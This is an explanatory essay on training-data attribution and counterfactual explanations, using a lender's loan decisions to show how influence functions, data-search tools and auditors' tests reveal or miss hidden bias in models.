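Training-data attribution is the search for training examples without which a model would have given a different output. The exact method is to remove an example and retrain the model, which is easy when the model is very simple. Suppose a lender estimates a self-employed applicant's chance of repaying from 10 earlier self-employed borrowers, 6 of whom repaid. The estimate is 60%. Without one of the borrowers who defaulted, it would be 6 ÷ 9 = 66.7%. If the lender requires at least 65%, its decision to refuse the applicant depended on that one record, and she would have good reason to ask whether the record was correct.

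Nobody can retrain a large network for every example, so researchers estimate the effect. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted influence functions, a tool from statistics, for this purpose in 2017. For a model trained on *n* examples,

change in output if example *z* is removed ≈ (1 ÷ *n*) × *g* × *H*⁻¹ × *g*ᵤ

where *g*ᵤ is how strongly the example's error pulls on the weights, *H* is how strongly the rest of the data hold them in place, and *g* is how much the output moves when the weights do. In the small example, the model has a single weight, the estimate of 0.6. Both *g* and *H* equal 1, and a default (recorded as 0) pulls with a strength of 0.6 − 0. The formula gives 0.6 ÷ 10 = 0.06, so it predicts 66%, which is close to the true 66.7%.

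In large networks the approximation is much rougher. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied it in 2023 to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Larger models drew more on training examples that shared an idea with the question than on ones that shared its words. But an example's estimated influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases, which suggests that the models generalised less broadly than they appeared to. In 2025, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published MAGIC, which works back through the whole training process and predicts the effect of removing data far more accurately, but it requires too much computation for routine use on the largest models.

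OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, needs less computation. It searches trillions of words of training text for passages that match a model's output word for word, and returns them within seconds. A match can show that a model is repeating a document, but not that the document caused the output, since the model might have written the same words without it. The search also requires access to the training data, which most companies keep secret.

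### Reasons that a counterfactual can hide

Suppose the lender's formula secretly subtracts 0.25 points from every woman's score. A woman with an income of £35,000 and a debt of £10,000 scores 1.75 − 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.5. The lender truthfully tells her that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. A man with the same income and debt scores 0.75 and needs only £40,000. Changing the woman's recorded sex would not have got her the loan either, so an auditor who sees only decisions and tests only her case will not detect the penalty. The auditor can detect it by comparing many men and women, which shows that women need £5,000 more income.

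*Can Counterfactuals Provide AI Explainability?* (Chang, 2020) describes a related case in which a biased system refuses anyone who is old and anyone with a low income. Robert is old and has a low income, so making him younger doesn't change the result, and Chang concludes that the method would fail to reveal age as a reason. This is right for a test that changes only age. A search that may change several features would find that Robert needed to be younger and to earn more. If the lender has barred the search from changing age, the search will find no solution, and the lender should treat that as a warning.

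A lender can also choose counterfactuals that serve its own interests. Many loans come at several interest rates, and a person may need different changes to qualify for each. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could describe only the changes needed for the rate that earns it the most, so the applicant might never learn that they could qualify for a cheaper loan. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a dishonest company can go further and train an unfair model whose counterfactuals look fair to an auditor. An auditor should therefore choose the distance, the permitted features and the test cases, and run the search independently.

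Some unlawful reasons for a design choice can't be detected from the model's behaviour. One developer might include applicants' postcodes because some areas flood, and another because they want to keep out a minority that lives in those areas. The two models could have identical weights. Only emails, design documents or testimony could show why each developer included postcodes.

### When someone has to look inside

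Testing a model from outside covers only the cases someone thinks to try. A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion possible files. If a hidden rule affects 1 applicant in 10,000, an auditor who tests 1,000 random files has about a 90% chance of missing it. In a readable model, the auditor could find the rule by reading the model. Searching a large network's internal state might not reveal the rule, but it may turn up a suspicious component that helps the auditor choose which files to test.

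Internal inspection is necessary for repairs and for predicting how a system will behave in conditions that nobody can reproduce in a test. It is also the only way to check a claim about how the system reaches its decisions, such as the claim that it never calculates an applicant's ethnicity, even as an intermediate step that rarely affects the result.

For a single refusal, outside tests usually come first because they take less work and answer the applicant's question. Internal findings also have to be checked with these tests. If a developer finds a neuron that responds to foreign surnames, she still has to change the surnames on real applications to learn whether this response affects anyone's loan.
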